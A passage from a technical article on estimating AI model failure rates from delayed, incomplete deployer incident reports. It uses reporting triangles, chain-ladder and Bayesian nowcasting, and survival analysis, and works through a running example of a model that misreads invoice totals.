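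The American laws have a similar gap, since a deployer could presumably report an incident to the state and never contact the developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe channels through which members of the public can report to the state, and California has one too. In California, the developer couldn't find the case in public records later, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, as the California Legislature explains in its summary of the bill. The state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

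Even a complete set of these reports would help little in estimating a failure rate. The California statute, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, requires four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York and Illinois require the same four. None of the three states requires the model version, the date of discovery or the amount of use. The US order on reporting automated-vehicle crashes doesn't require the amount of use either.

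### A record that supports an estimate

A developer can use its contracts with deployers to ask for the details missing from their reports. The table lists the fields the developer needs, filled in for the invoice whose total the model misread in January.

| Field | Example | What the developer cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of failure | 9 January | Build a reporting triangle, and so estimate how many reports are still to come |
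| Date of discovery | 31 January | Tell slow detection from slow forwarding |
| Date of receipt | 21 March | Measure the reporting delay |
| Model version and configuration | Version name; standard invoice prompt; no human check | Estimate a rate for one version or compare two |
| Exposure for the period | 210,000 invoices in January, all on this version | Calculate any rate or compare deployers |
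| How someone found the failure | Monthly reconciliation by a customer | Estimate how many failures nobody reports, or tell a worse model from a better search |
| Request identifier and saved exchange | Identifier, image and returned total | Remove duplicates and false reports reliably |
| Statement for periods without failures | Not applicable in this case | Tell a deployer that found no failures from one that doesn't report |

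The developer should record the date of receipt itself. The deployer has to supply the other two dates, but it will sometimes know only that a failure happened between two accounting checks, so the form should accept an earliest and a latest date. If the developer discarded reports without an exact date, it would mostly lose failures that took a long time to notice. The remaining reports would make the usual delay look too short, and the developer would underestimate how many reports were still to come.

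"Discovery" also needs a definition. The bookkeeper noticed the wrong total on 31 January and wrote to the software company on 7 February. A legal deadline for the company might start on the later date, but the earlier date is more useful for an estimate because it separates the time taken to notice a failure from the time the report spends in queues.

These two parts of the delay can change independently. In the running example, 160 of April's failures will eventually be reported, and 64 of those reports, or 40%, arrive by the end of the month. If deployers had started forwarding complaints faster in April, so that 60% arrived by then, the developer would have 96 reports. If it still assumed that 40% had arrived, it would expect 240 in all and wrongly conclude that failures had risen by 50%. With discovery dates, the developer could see that only the gap between discovery and receipt had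 shrunk.

The deployer has to report its exposure separately for each model version. Suppose it runs 3 million tasks in a month, 2 million on the old version and 1 million on the new one, and sends four reports about each. The two versions look equally reliable if only the monthly total is known, but the split shows 2 reports per million tasks for the old version and 4 for the new one. Eight reports are too few to prove that the rates differ, but even with many more, the rates couldn't be compared without the split.

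The configuration includes the deployer's instructions to the model, the tools the model can use, any fine-tuning, and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. Deployers won't describe all of this in every report, but they can register each configuration once, give it a short name, and use that name in their reports until the configuration changes.

How a failure was found matters because deployers change how they look for failures. If all deployers in the example installed an automatic checker that raised the reporting share from 25% to 50%, reports would double with no change in the model. If deployers record whether the checker or a customer found each failure, the developer can compare customer complaints from before and after the checker was installed. This comparison is misleading if the checker catches errors before customers see them, because complaints then fall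 even though the model hasn't improved. The developer can also use the records to see which failures two separate searches both found, and so estimate how many both missed.

The deployer should save the exchange as soon as someone suspects a failure, because API logs usually last about 30 days and the report on the misread invoice took 71 days to arrive. When Article 26 starts to apply, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. For everything else, the contract has to set the period, which should cover the longest delay the developer expects plus the time its reviewers need to reach a verdict.

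### Statements that there were no failures

Each deployer should also send a statement every month, even when it has no failures to report. Without one, the developer can't tell whether the deployer looked for failures and found none, found some and didn't report them, or never looked. Programmes that track polio use the same method, called zero reporting, in which clinics send in a form even if they have seen no cases.

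Silence from a single deployer is weak evidence of a reporting problem because failures are so rare. At the example's rate of 8 failures per million tasks, a deployer that runs 100,000 tasks a month and reports a quarter of its failures will send an average of 0.2 reports a month. It will have none to send in 82% of months and in 9% of years. A developer that treated a silent year as a breach of contract would wrongly accuse about one in eleven such deployers each year.

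A useful statement gives the period, the number of tasks by version, how the deployer looked for failures, and the date as of which it knew of none. The date matters because a truthful "none" can later prove wrong. If the bookkeeping software company had sent its January statement on 5 February, it would have reported no failures, because the bookkeeper didn't write until 7 February. The company should then add the misread invoice to its next statement under the original date, 9 January. The developer can then correct January's count without losing the record of what the deployer knew in early February.

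Deployers may start reporting "no failures" without checking. A developer can make this harder by also asking for a number that an employee has to look up, such as how many customer complaints the deployer reviewed that month. A report of no failures among 340 complaints shows that somebody did some work. If the deployer reviewed no complaints, its report of no failures is little evidence about the model. Either report is still more informative than none.

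### Why deployers hold back

Liability gives deployers a reason not to report failures, since a customer's lawyer may later ask for the report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025) mentions possible civil claims as well as fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the EU's reporting rules. The Commission tries to ease this concern by stating in its template for the largest models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. A contract can contain the same promise, but it binds only the parties, so it doesn't stop an injured customer from suing over the facts.

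Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of a problem also give it a reason to stay unaware. A deployer that never checks its invoices will rarely have anything to report, and it breaks no deadline. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena point out that if a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be, a company does better by skipping it or doing it badly. They propose a minimum requirement. A contract could require the deployer to examine a fixed number of randomly chosen outputs every month, whether or not anyone has complained. Without such a rule, the most careful deployers will send the most reports and may appear to have the worst results.

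Confidentiality is a particular obstacle for AI because the evidence is often a customer's document. A company that chose an account without data retention will not want to email a customer's invoice to the developer. The contract can let the company black out names and amounts that don't affect whether the output counts as a failure, or keep the exchange on its own systems and let a reviewer inspect it there. The contract should also bar the developer from using reports for sales or training, or as grounds for cutting off the company's access.

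Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws let companies anonymise and combine their reports. Anonymising reports does much more harm to a failure-rate estimate than combining them. Monthly counts, broken down by month of failure, version and method of discovery, are enough to build the reporting triangle and take far less work than individual records. With only counts, the developer can't check for duplicates and false reports, but it can partly make up for this by asking for full records of a random sample. If reports are anonymous, the developer can't match them to each deployer's exposure or see which deployers are silent. An independent intermediary could solve this by giving each deployer a permanent code and attaching it to both the failure reports and the task counts.

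Reports also have to be quick to file, because few bookkeepers will spend ten minutes on a form about a total they can correct in seconds. The developer can fill in most of the fields automatically if the product has a button that captures the identifier, version and time when someone corrects an output. Arnold and Llerena propose sending a brief notice first and the details later when a fast report would get in the way of fixing the problem. For events that are not urgent, they propose periodic reports. A monthly batch is enough for common failures, provided that it lists the dates for each failure separately.

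A developer might also pay for reports, but the form of payment affects the data. A credit for each reported failure would encourage deployers to send trivial and mistaken reports. A discount for each complete monthly statement would be the same whether the deployer reported zero failures or twelve.

Little evidence so far shows which of these measures work. Article 73 covers hardly any systems yet, and California's first summaries will appear only in 2027. Those summaries will concern severe incidents, so they will reveal little about whether a button or a discount makes people report wrong invoice totals. A developer could test the button by giving it to a random half of its deployers and comparing how many failures per million tasks each half reports.

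Contract terms work best for API customers, who deal with the developer directly. Customers of a cloud platform may have their main agreement with the platform, so the developer has to persuade the platform to include the reporting terms or pass the reports on. With downloaded weights, the developer can request reports in the licence and publish a form, but it often doesn't know who has deployed the model. Companies that volunteer reports probably monitor their systems better than the rest, so their reports can reveal kinds of failure but don't give a failure rate for all users of the weights.

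## Correcting for reports that have not arrived yet

Once every report has a date of failure and a date of receipt, the developer can estimate how many reports are still to come. Epidemiologists call the result a nowcast, an estimate of how many events have already happened, including those not yet reported. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) explains that epidemiologists, like insurers, arrange their counts in a reporting triangle.

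### The chain-ladder method

The chain ladder is one of the methods insurers use most to set reserves, according to *A method based on individual claims in order to estimate the reserve*. It fills in the empty corner of the triangle by assuming that reports about recent failures will arrive at the same pace as reports about older ones.

The calculation uses running totals. In the running example, January's 8, 6, 4 and 2 reports become 8, 14, 18 and 20. February's 16, 12 and 8 become 16, 28 and 36, March's 32 and 24 become 32 and 56, and April has only its 64. The developer then measures how much the totals grow from one column to the next, using every month that has reached both columns:

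- from the same month to one month later: (14 + 28 + 56) / (8 + 16 + 32) = 1.75
- from one month to two: (18 + 36) / (14 + 28) = 1.286
- from two months to three: 20 / 18 = 1.111

All three steps remain for April, so its estimate is 64 × 1.75 × 1.286 × 1.111 = 160. Two steps remain for March and one for February.

| Month of failure | Reports held | Factor still to apply | Completed count | Held per million tasks | Completed per million tasks |
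|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| February | 36 | 1.111 | 40 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| March | 56 | 1.429 | 80 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| April | 64 | 2.5 | 160 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

After this correction, the apparent improvement since January disappears. The developer holds 176 reports and can expect another 124. The corrected rate of 2.0 still includes only reported failures and is a quarter of the true rate.

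A warranty table can look just like a reporting triangle but have empty cells for a different reason. Wu (2012), in *Warranty data analysis*, sets out claims by date of sale and months in service. The recent corner of that table is empty mainly because the newest products haven't been in use long enough to fail, so filling it in means forecasting future failures rather than estimating past ones that haven't been reported yet.

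The chain ladder can also be expressed as a statistical model. An article in *Casualty Actuarial Society Forum Spring 1994* (1994) treats it as a two-way analysis of variance, with one effect for each row and one for each column, fitted to the logarithms of the counts. When reports are scarce, some counts can be zero, and zero has no logarithm. A Poisson model with the same row and column effects can handle zero counts, and its maximum-likelihood estimates are exactly those of the chain ladder.

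### Why the average delay so far is too short

Averaging the delays of the reports already received underestimates the true average delay, because reports with long delays are the most likely to be missing. A report that arrives three months after an April failure, for instance, won't reach the developer until July. In the example, 120 of the 176 reports received came in the month of the failure, 42 a month later, 12 after two months and 2 after three. Their average delay is 0.41 months, but the true average is 1.0. A developer that took 120/176, or 68%, as the fraction arriving in the same month would estimate 94 reports for April instead of 160.

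Rapid growth makes this bias worse. If the model had handled 10 million tasks every month, the average observed delay would be 0.67 months, still too short but closer to the true average. With use doubling every month, most failures are recent, and the developer has received only the quickest reports of them.

Statisticians call such delays right-truncated, because each one enters the data only if it is shorter than the time from the failure to the closing date. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, treat the general case, in which an individual comes to notice at a second event and the analyst then looks up the date of the first. The remedy is to ask how likely each delay was, given that it was short enough to be seen. Write *p*(*d*) for the probability of a delay of *d* months, *F*(*c*) for the probability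 of a delay of at most *c* months, and *c* for the number of months from the failure to the closing date. The likelihood is then a product over all reports:

L = ∏ *p*(*d*) / *F*(*c*)

A March report that took one month contributes *p*(1)/*F*(1). An April report contributes *p*(0)/*F*(0), which equals 1 for any delay pattern. April's 64 reports therefore do not affect the estimated delays, although they make up more than a third of the data and dominated the simple average.

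In this example nobody needs a computer to maximise the likelihood. The calculation starts with the longest delay and works backwards:

1. Of January's 20 reports, 18 arrived within two months, so *F*(2) = 18/20 = 0.9.
2. January and February have 54 reports that arrived within two months, and 42 of these arrived within one. So *F*(1) = 0.9 × 42/54 = 0.7.
3. January to March have 98 reports that arrived within one month, and 56 of these arrived in the same month. So *F*(0) = 0.7 × 56/98 = 0.4.

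These are the true values. The three fractions, 18/20, 42/54 and 56/98, are the reciprocals of the chain-ladder factors, so the two methods give the same answer.

An advantage of the likelihood is that it can include causes of delay. Kalbfleisch and Lawless work with the reverse-time hazard, the probability that a delay is exactly *d* given that it is at most *d*. In one of their models, a characteristic of the case raises *F* to a power. If the power were 0.5 for deployers with a one-click report button, the fractions of reports that arrive in the same month, within one month and within two months would rise from 40%, 70% and 90% to 63%, 84% and 95%. Because a single number describes the whole change, the developer can estimate it from fewer reports than a separate triangle for each group would need. Brookmeyer and Liao, in *The analysis of delays in disease reporting*, showed for AIDS data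 that ordinary regression software can fit models to truncated delays.

Car makers need to know the pattern of reporting delays to estimate a rate of claims per unit of use. Kalbfleisch, Lawless and Robinson (1991) estimate the expected number of warranty claims per car by time in service, correcting for the lag before a claim enters the database. They use a log-linear Poisson model, in which the logarithm of the expected count is a sum of effects. Their method works whether the delay distribution is already known or has to be estimated together with the claim rate. They also forecast the number and cost of claims, with standard errors.

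With a constant rate and known delays, a Poisson model of this kind leads to a convenient formula:

reported-failure rate = reports held / Σ (tasks in month × fraction arrived)

January's 10 million tasks count in full, February's 20 million at 90%, March's 40 million at 70% and April's 80 million at 40%, for a total of 88 million. Dividing the 176 reports by this total gives a rate of 2.0 per million tasks, whereas dividing by all 150 million tasks would give 1.2. The formula adjusts the number of tasks instead of the number of reports, and it gives less weight per task to months whose reports are less complete.

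### Testing the correction

The early AIDS epidemic shows how large the correction can be. By 31 March 1987, the US Centers for Disease Control had reported 33,350 cases, but *Delay in Reporting Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* estimates that doctors had diagnosed 42,670. The official count was therefore missing 22% of cases. An estimated 70% of reports took two months or more to arrive, so a count of diagnoses from the last few weeks would have to be multiplied by at least 3.3. The median delay had also grown by 0.6 months since mid-1986, so correction factors based on older cases would have been too small.

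The 42,670 figure is an estimate that depends on the delay distribution, so it can't confirm that the method works. To test the method, the analyst has to apply it to the data available at an earlier date and compare the result with the reports that arrived later.

A developer can run this test every month. At the end of March, the example's triangle contained 8, 6 and 4 reports for January, 16 and 12 for February, and 32 for March. The chain ladder would have predicted 24 more reports about March failures during April, 8 about February and none about January. The developer received 24, 8 and 2. The chain ladder missed the two January reports because, at the end of March, the developer had not yet observed any month long enough to see a three-month delay.

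### Months with few reports

Multiplying an early count by 2.5 also multiplies its random variation. Suppose a new model version handles 5 million tasks in April. If it is as reliable as the old one, deployers will eventually send 10 reports on average, 4 of them by the end of the month. But there is a 9% chance that at most one report arrives in April and an 11% chance that at least seven do. The chain ladder would forecast an eventual total of 2.5 reports from one early report, 17.5 from seven, and zero from none.

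In 1972, the actuaries Ronald Bornhuetter and Ronald Ferguson proposed a steadier estimate. It keeps the reports that have arrived and takes those still to come from a prior expectation:

completed count = reports held + expected total × (1 − fraction arrived)

Insurers usually base the expected total on premiums. The developer can base it on the number of tasks and the old version's rate, which here gives an expected total of 10 reports. With 60% of reports still to arrive, one report so far gives an estimated total of 1 + 10 × 0.6 = 7, and seven reports give 13.

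Bayesian nowcasting is a compromise between these two methods. The analyst starts with a distribution of plausible rates and updates it with the reports. If the expected total has a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, and the counts are Poisson, the answer again fits on one line:

completed count = reports held + (1 − *F*) × (*a* + reports held) / (*b* + *F*)

Here *F* is the fraction of reports that have arrived, *a*/*b* is the expected total, and *b* sets how firmly the analyst believes in that total. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 1, the prior belief carries as much weight as one fully reported month with 10 reports. A very large *b*, with *a*/*b* held at 10, gives the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate. Values of *a* and *b* close to zero give the chain ladder estimate.

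| Reports by the end of April | Chain ladder | Bornhuetter-Ferguson | Bayesian, *a* = 10 and *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 13 | 14.3 |

A steady estimate is slow to show real change. If the new version fails twice as often as the old one, the developer can expect 8 reports by the end of April and 20 once all reports have arrived. From those 8, the chain ladder estimates a total of 20, the Bayesian model 15.7 and Bornhuetter-Ferguson 14. So Bornhuetter-Ferguson is useful for planning how many reviewers to hire, but a poor way to find out whether a new version is worse.

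Full Bayesian nowcasts also estimate the delays and can let the failure rate drift from month to month. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* describes such a model, by Höhle and an der Heiden, for infections with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in Germany. It also applies a nowcast to severe respiratory illness in Brazil, where the delay pattern may differ between regions but the estimate for each region also uses data from the others. A developer could treat deployers in the same way. The estimated delay pattern would then be close to the average for a deployer with three reports a year, and based mainly on the deployer's own reports if it had three hundred.

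In the main example, the estimate of 160 reports for April has a range of 107 to 213, or 1.3 to 2.7 reports per million tasks, based on a rough calculation that assumes Poisson counts and allows two standard errors either way. About two thirds of the variance comes from the three chain-ladder factors, which the developer estimated from a few dozen reports.

The Poisson distribution makes this range too narrow if failures come in clusters, for example because one faulty update makes the model misread hundreds of invoices. A negative binomial distribution allows for this extra variation, known as overdispersion. Its variance is μ + μ²/*k*, where μ is the mean and a smaller *k* means more clustering. For April, with 96 reports still expected, the standard deviation of the number still to come is about 10 under a Poisson distribution and 32 under a negative binomial with *k* = 10. Kalbfleisch,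 Lawless and Robinson also extend their model to allow for extra-Poisson variation.

The delay pattern can also fluctuate from period to period. In 1994 Lawless, like several actuaries of the time, allowed for this by drawing each period's delay probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 100%. This distribution doesn't suit every cause of fluctuation. If a new version goes live on 20 April, all of its April failures fall late in the month, so a smaller share of their reports than usual arrives in April and a larger share arrives in each of the following months. These later shares tend to rise together, but any two shares in a Dirichlet distribution tend to move in opposite directions. Measuring delays in days from each failure, instead of in calendar months, removes this problem.

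For months with plenty of reports and a steady delay pattern, the chain ladder is enough, and anyone can check it with a calculator. Bornhuetter-Ferguson is better for the newest month and for small deployers, if the expected rate comes from comparable use. A Bayesian model is worth the extra work when a decision depends on the range or when deployers differ in their delays. A developer that is in no hurry can leave out the newest months. Wu, in *A review on coarse warranty data and analysis*, gives the example of a manufacturer that in the middle of a month counts claims only up to the end of the month before last, and so misses only claims that take more than a month and a half to arrive. When use is growing fast, this method loses much of the data. In the running example, leaving out March and April would discard 80% of the tasks.

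### Batches, long delays and missing dates

All these methods fail if reports start to arrive in a different way. Suppose the deployers that account for half of the reports send nothing until April and then upload their whole backlog. The developer ends April with the same 176 reports about the same months, but many have the wrong delay:

| Month of failure | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Chain-ladder count | Per million tasks |
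|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 20 | 2.0 |
| February | 8 | 6 | 22 | | 80 | 4.0 |
| March | 16 | 40 | | | 267 | 6.7 |
| April | 64 | | | | 838 | 10.5 |

The chain ladder treats the upload as part of the normal reporting pattern, so it estimates that most reports arrive late. It then multiplies April's 64 reports by 13, even though April's reporting is as complete as before, and the failure rate appears to have risen fivefold.

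A batch is easy to recognise because the inflated cells (11, 22 and 40) lie on one diagonal, the reports received in April. Comparing each cell with the model's expected count would also reveal it, a check that Kalbfleisch, Lawless and Robinson recommend for warranty claims. The developer can then estimate the factors from the deployers that report regularly. These are again 1.75, 1.286 and 1.111, and applying them to all 64 reports gives 160, since the upload brought the late deployers fully up to date. If the change is permanent, as when deployers automate their reporting, the old factors are no longer valid and faster reporting can be mistaken for a rise in failures.

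Delays longer than the observation window cause an error that is harder to notice. The calculation above assumed that every report arrives within three months. If a fifth of them took longer, because some customers find wrong totals only at the annual audit, January's 20 reports would be 80% of an eventual 25. The chain ladder would still give 2.0 per million tasks in every month, when the correct figure is 2.5. The truncated likelihood also misses these late reports, because it estimates only how delays are distributed within the longest observed period.

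Actuaries multiply the result by a tail factor, here 1/0.8 = 1.25, which they estimate from older policies. For AIDS, where about 5% of the reports took more than three years, three years of data would need a factor of about 1.05. AI developers often have no equivalent of older policies, because a version may be out of service before its first month is fully reported. They have to estimate the tail from earlier versions with similar deployers. The developer can't tell from the triangle alone whether a missing report will take five years or never arrive.

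Missing failure dates are the third problem in warranty data. Wu distinguishes two kinds of delay. The first is the time the manufacturer takes to check a claim and enter it into the database. This is usually less than three months, and both dates eventually become available. The second is the time an owner waits before making a claim. For example, the owner of a car with a small oil leak may keep driving until the warranty is about to expire, and nobody may ever learn when the leak began. Wu found no research on cases with both delays, though reports of AI failures often have both.

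Discarding undated reports loses mostly the slow ones, and treating the date of receipt as the date of failure makes every delay zero. The developer can instead spread undated reports over the possible months, but it needs the right proportions. Say that 49 of the 98 reports received in April have no failure date. The delay pattern of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would assign about 20 of them to April, 15 to March, 10 to February and 5 to January. This ignores the growth in use. If the failure rate is constant, each month's share is proportional to its tasks times the probability of the matching delay:

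- April: 80 × 0.4 = 32
- March: 40 × 0.3 = 12
- February: 20 × 0.2 = 4
- January: 10 × 0.1 = 1

These happen to add up to 49, so they are also the numbers of reports to assign. The first method would have moved 12 of April's failures into earlier months and understated the recent count. The calculation is circular, though, because it needs the delay pattern and the failure rate that the developer is trying to estimate. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) addresses the same problem in infection records that lack dates of first symptoms. A single Bayesian model can estimate the missing dates, the delays and the counts together, so the result reflects the uncertainty about the dates.

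### Delays measured for AI incidents

The best published figures on AI reporting delays come from Abraham and colleagues, who measured the time from an incident to its report in the press-based AI Incident Database. The 170-day average for autonomous vehicles conceals an extremely uneven pattern. The researchers fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. It suited the data better than the exponential and Weibull distributions. Its parameters are μ = 2.84 and σ = 2.59, from which the typical delays follow:

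- median = e^μ = 17 days
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = about 490 days

The mean is higher than the median because a few very long delays raise the mean but barely affect the median. Under the fitted curve, about 4% of delays exceed five years, and these account for 78% of the mean. Abraham and colleagues excluded delays of more than five years as invalid, which helps explain why they observed an average of 170 days rather than 490.

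For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median reporting delay was 1 day and the mean was 17 days. For example, 100 incidents would produce these figures if 90 were reported after 1 day and 10 after 161 days. Some fakes are reported in the news within hours, while others are probably discovered only when a victim realizes there was a fraud. Before 2019, delays of several years were common because contributors added old cases to the database.

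A developer can't correct its counts with the mean or median delay alone. Suppose failures occur evenly through a 30-day month and the developer counts the reports on the last day. If every report took 17 days, 43% would have arrived, and the developer would need to multiply its count by 2.3. The mixture of ninety quick reports and ten slow ones also has a mean delay of 17 days, but 87% would have arrived and the factor would be 1.15.

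The published delays may also be too short. They describe incidents already in the database, and an incident from August 2025 could enter data that ended in September only if it was reported quickly. Abraham and colleagues don't describe a correction for this truncation. They correct the deepfake counts for only the last four months, since 97.7% of recent incidents appeared in the database within four months, and they never multiply a month's count by more than five. This cap prevents absurd estimates based on one or two early reports but, as they acknowledge, leaves the count too low whenever less than a fifth of the reports have arrived.

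For autonomous vehicles, they corrected the counts for the last six months, a window chosen to cover 95% of the observed delays. But under the fitted log-normal curve, only 82% of delays fall within six months. If the curve is right, the database is still missing 18% of a month's incidents after six months, when the correction treats that month as nearly complete. An analyst who uses these results has to choose between the curve and the observed delays. The choice matters most for the slowest reports, and 75 incidents provide little information about those.

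California's compulsory collision reports can be used to check how much of the problem is due to delay. From 2019 to early 2025, companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state, while the database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, and most of the collisions never entered it. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Shifting the database series by two months to allow for slow press coverage raised the correlation to 0.20, but no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

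## Using time to failure when many deployers have reported none

Many deployers never appear in a reporting triangle because they have sent no reports. If one of them has run five million tasks without a failure, that is evidence about the model, but a method that starts from reports ignores it. Warranty analysts have the same problem with products that are still working, and they solve it with survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event happens.

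Survival analysis is most useful for rare failures. In the running example, the model fails 8 times per million tasks, so a deployer of any size soon has a failure. But suppose the developer wants the rate of class C failures alone, in which someone pays the wrong amount. Of its 100 deployers, 20 have reported a first such failure, after 30 million tasks in total. Another 50 have run 120 million tasks and confirm that they had none. The remaining 30 are silent deployers, which have run 50 million tasks and sent neither a failure report nor a statement that they had no failures.

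### Hazard, survival and likelihood

Survival analysis needs a clock, and as with exposure, tasks are a better unit than months. If *t* is the number of tasks a deployer has run, in millions, three functions describe when its first failure comes:

- The survival function *S*(*t*) is the probability that the deployer has had no failure by *t*.
- The density *f*(*t*) is the rate at which *S*(*t*) falls, and so the relative likelihood of a first failure at *t*.
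- The hazard *h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*)/*S*(*t*) is the failure rate at *t* among deployers that have had no failure so far.

With a constant hazard λ, the survival function is e^(−λ*t*) and the density is λe^(−λ*t*). For example, at 0.1 failures per million tasks, 61% of deployers would complete 5 million tasks without a failure.

A product's hazard often changes with age, and engineers usually describe this with the Weibull distribution, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/η)^β). The scale η sets the typical lifetime. The hazard rises if the shape β is above 1, stays constant if β is 1, and falls if β is below 1. Hong, Meeker and McCalley (2009), in *Prediction of Remaining Life of Power Transformers*, estimated a β of about 2 for an energy company's older transformers and about 5 for its newer ones. Both values indicate wear, which fits how transformers' paper insulation slowly degrades until they fail.

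The likelihood of the data has one factor for each deployer. A deployer that first failed at *t*ᵢ contributes the density *f*(*t*ᵢ). A deployer that has run *c*ⱼ million tasks without a failure contributes the survival probability *S*(*c*ⱼ), because the developer knows only that any first failure comes later:

L = ∏ *f*(*t*ᵢ) × ∏ *S*(*c*ⱼ)

With a constant hazard, this simplifies to λ^*d* × e^(−λ*T*). Here *d* is the number of deployers that failed, and *T* is the number of tasks that all deployers ran up to their first failure or their latest confirmation. The likelihood is highest where its logarithm, *d* log λ − λ*T*, has a slope of zero, which gives

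λ = *d* / *T*

The estimate is therefore failures divided by total exposure. For the 70 deployers that responded, it is 20/150, or 0.133 per million tasks. Using only the 20 deployers that failed would give 20/30, or 0.67, which is five times as high. *Peculiarities of Censored Data Analysis in Automotive Industry Applications* (1999) makes the same point about cars, where a correct estimate needs the mileage of the components that did not fail.

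*T* should include only use during which a failure would have entered the data. The energy company's records began in 1980, and 441 of its 710 transformers had been installed before then. Any transformer that failed before 1980 was missing from the data, so counting the survivors' earlier years as failure-free service would have overstated how long transformers last. Hong and colleagues therefore divided each older transformer's factor by the transformer's probability of surviving until 1980.

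Deployers can also start reporting late. Suppose one agrees to send reports after running 6 million tasks, then runs 4 million more without a failure. Others may have failed and cancelled before anyone asked them to report, so this deployer should contribute *S*(10)/*S*(6) instead of *S*(10). With a constant hazard the ratio is e^(−4λ), so the deployer adds only its last 4 million tasks to *T*.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

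The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the survival function doesn't assume a constant hazard or any other shape. At each failure, it multiplies the previous estimate by the share of observed deployers that did not fail:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ), over all failure times *t*ᵢ up to *t*

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of deployers that first fail at *t*ᵢ, and *n*ᵢ is the number still under observation and without a failure just before *t*ᵢ. Suppose four of ten deployers had their first failure after 0.5, 2, 4 and 8 million tasks, and the other six had run 1, 2.5, 3, 5, 6 and 9 million tasks without a failure.

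| First failure at (million tasks) | Deployers under observation | Share that did not fail | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 4 | 5 | 4/5 | 63% |
| 8 | 2 | 1/2 | 32% |

When the records of a deployer without a failure end, the number of deployers under observation falls, but the survival estimate stays the same. Six of the ten deployers had no failure, but five of those six had run fewer than 8 million tasks, so the survival estimate after 8 million tasks is 32% rather than 60%.

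The table can also be used to check the assumption that the hazard is constant. The ten deployers had 4 failures in 41 million tasks, or 0.098 per million. If that rate were constant, 68% of deployers would complete 4 million tasks without a failure, and 46% would complete 8 million. The Kaplan-Meier estimates are lower, which suggests that the hazard rises, but the evidence is weak because the last estimate depends on two deployers.

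### Silent deployers

The Kaplan-Meier estimate requires the analyst to know whether each unit failed or was still working when observation ended, as McKeague and Subramanian, in *Product-limit Estimators and Cox Regression with Missing Censoring Information*, point out. Silent deployers don't supply this information. The developer may know from its billing records that they ran 50 million tasks, but not whether any of them had a class C failure. The estimate depends on what it assumes about them:

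| Assumption about the 30 silent deployers | Failures | Tasks (millions) | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fail as often as the rest, so the developer leaves them out | 20 | 150 | 0.133 |
| They had no failures | 20 | 200 | 0.10 |
| Each had one failure, at the end of its record | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |

McKeague and Subramanian's method for unknown outcomes assumes they are missing completely at random, which corresponds to the first row. Under that assumption, if the silent deployers are of similar size, about six of them would have had a failure they didn't report. The second row is correct if deployers report every failure but don't confirm when they had none. The third row is closer to the truth if deployers are silent because they fear liability.

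The rate could be even higher than 0.25. If the silent deployers had their failures soon after they started, they would add 30 failures and almost no failure-free use, and the rate would approach 50/150, or 0.33. By comparison, chance alone gives the first estimate a range of about 0.07 to 0.19 (two standard errors either way). More deployers would narrow that range, but the gap between the three rows would remain if the same share stayed silent.

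### Databases that hold only failures

For downloaded weights, the developer may have nothing except the failure reports. *Use of Truncated Regression Methods to Estimate the Shelf Life* describes a database of this kind. Experimenters stored product samples at various temperatures and ended each trial after 270 days, but they kept no record of how many samples had not yet spoiled. The recorded times are right-truncated, like the reporting delays in the previous section, so the likelihood again divides each density by the probability of failing in time:

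L = ∏ *f*(*t*ᵢ) / *F*(*c*ᵢ)

Here *F*(*c*) = 1 − *S*(*c*), and *c*ᵢ is the number of tasks the company would have run by the closing date if it had not failed. The formula worked for reporting delays because most reports arrive within the period observed, but when failures are rare, most companies reach the closing date without one.

If each company would run 1 million tasks by the closing date and the hazard is constant, the truncated density is λe^(−λ*t*)/(1 − e^(−λ)), with *t* in millions of tasks. When λ is small, whatever its exact value, this density is close to 1 for every *t* between 0 and 1, so a rare failure is about equally likely to occur at any point in the record.

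| | 0.1 failures per million tasks | 0.01 failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time of the recorded failures (million tasks) | 0.492 | 0.499 |
| Companies needed to produce 20 recorded failures | about 210 | about 2,000 |

The developer would need about 6,000 failures to separate these two averages by two standard errors. No other feature of the times would help, because with a constant hazard and a common cut-off the likelihood depends on the times only through their average. But the number of companies differs between the two cases by a factor of nearly ten, so 20 failures would be enough to tell the cases apart if the developer had a reliable count of companies.

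Kalbfleisch and Lawless warn that an analysis that ignores truncation can be biased. Here, the 20 failures occurred after an average of half a million tasks, so an analyst who ignored truncation would count 20 failures in 10 million tasks, or 2 per million. The estimate would be the same at either true rate, so it would be 20 times too high in one case and 200 times too high in the other.

### Following up a sample

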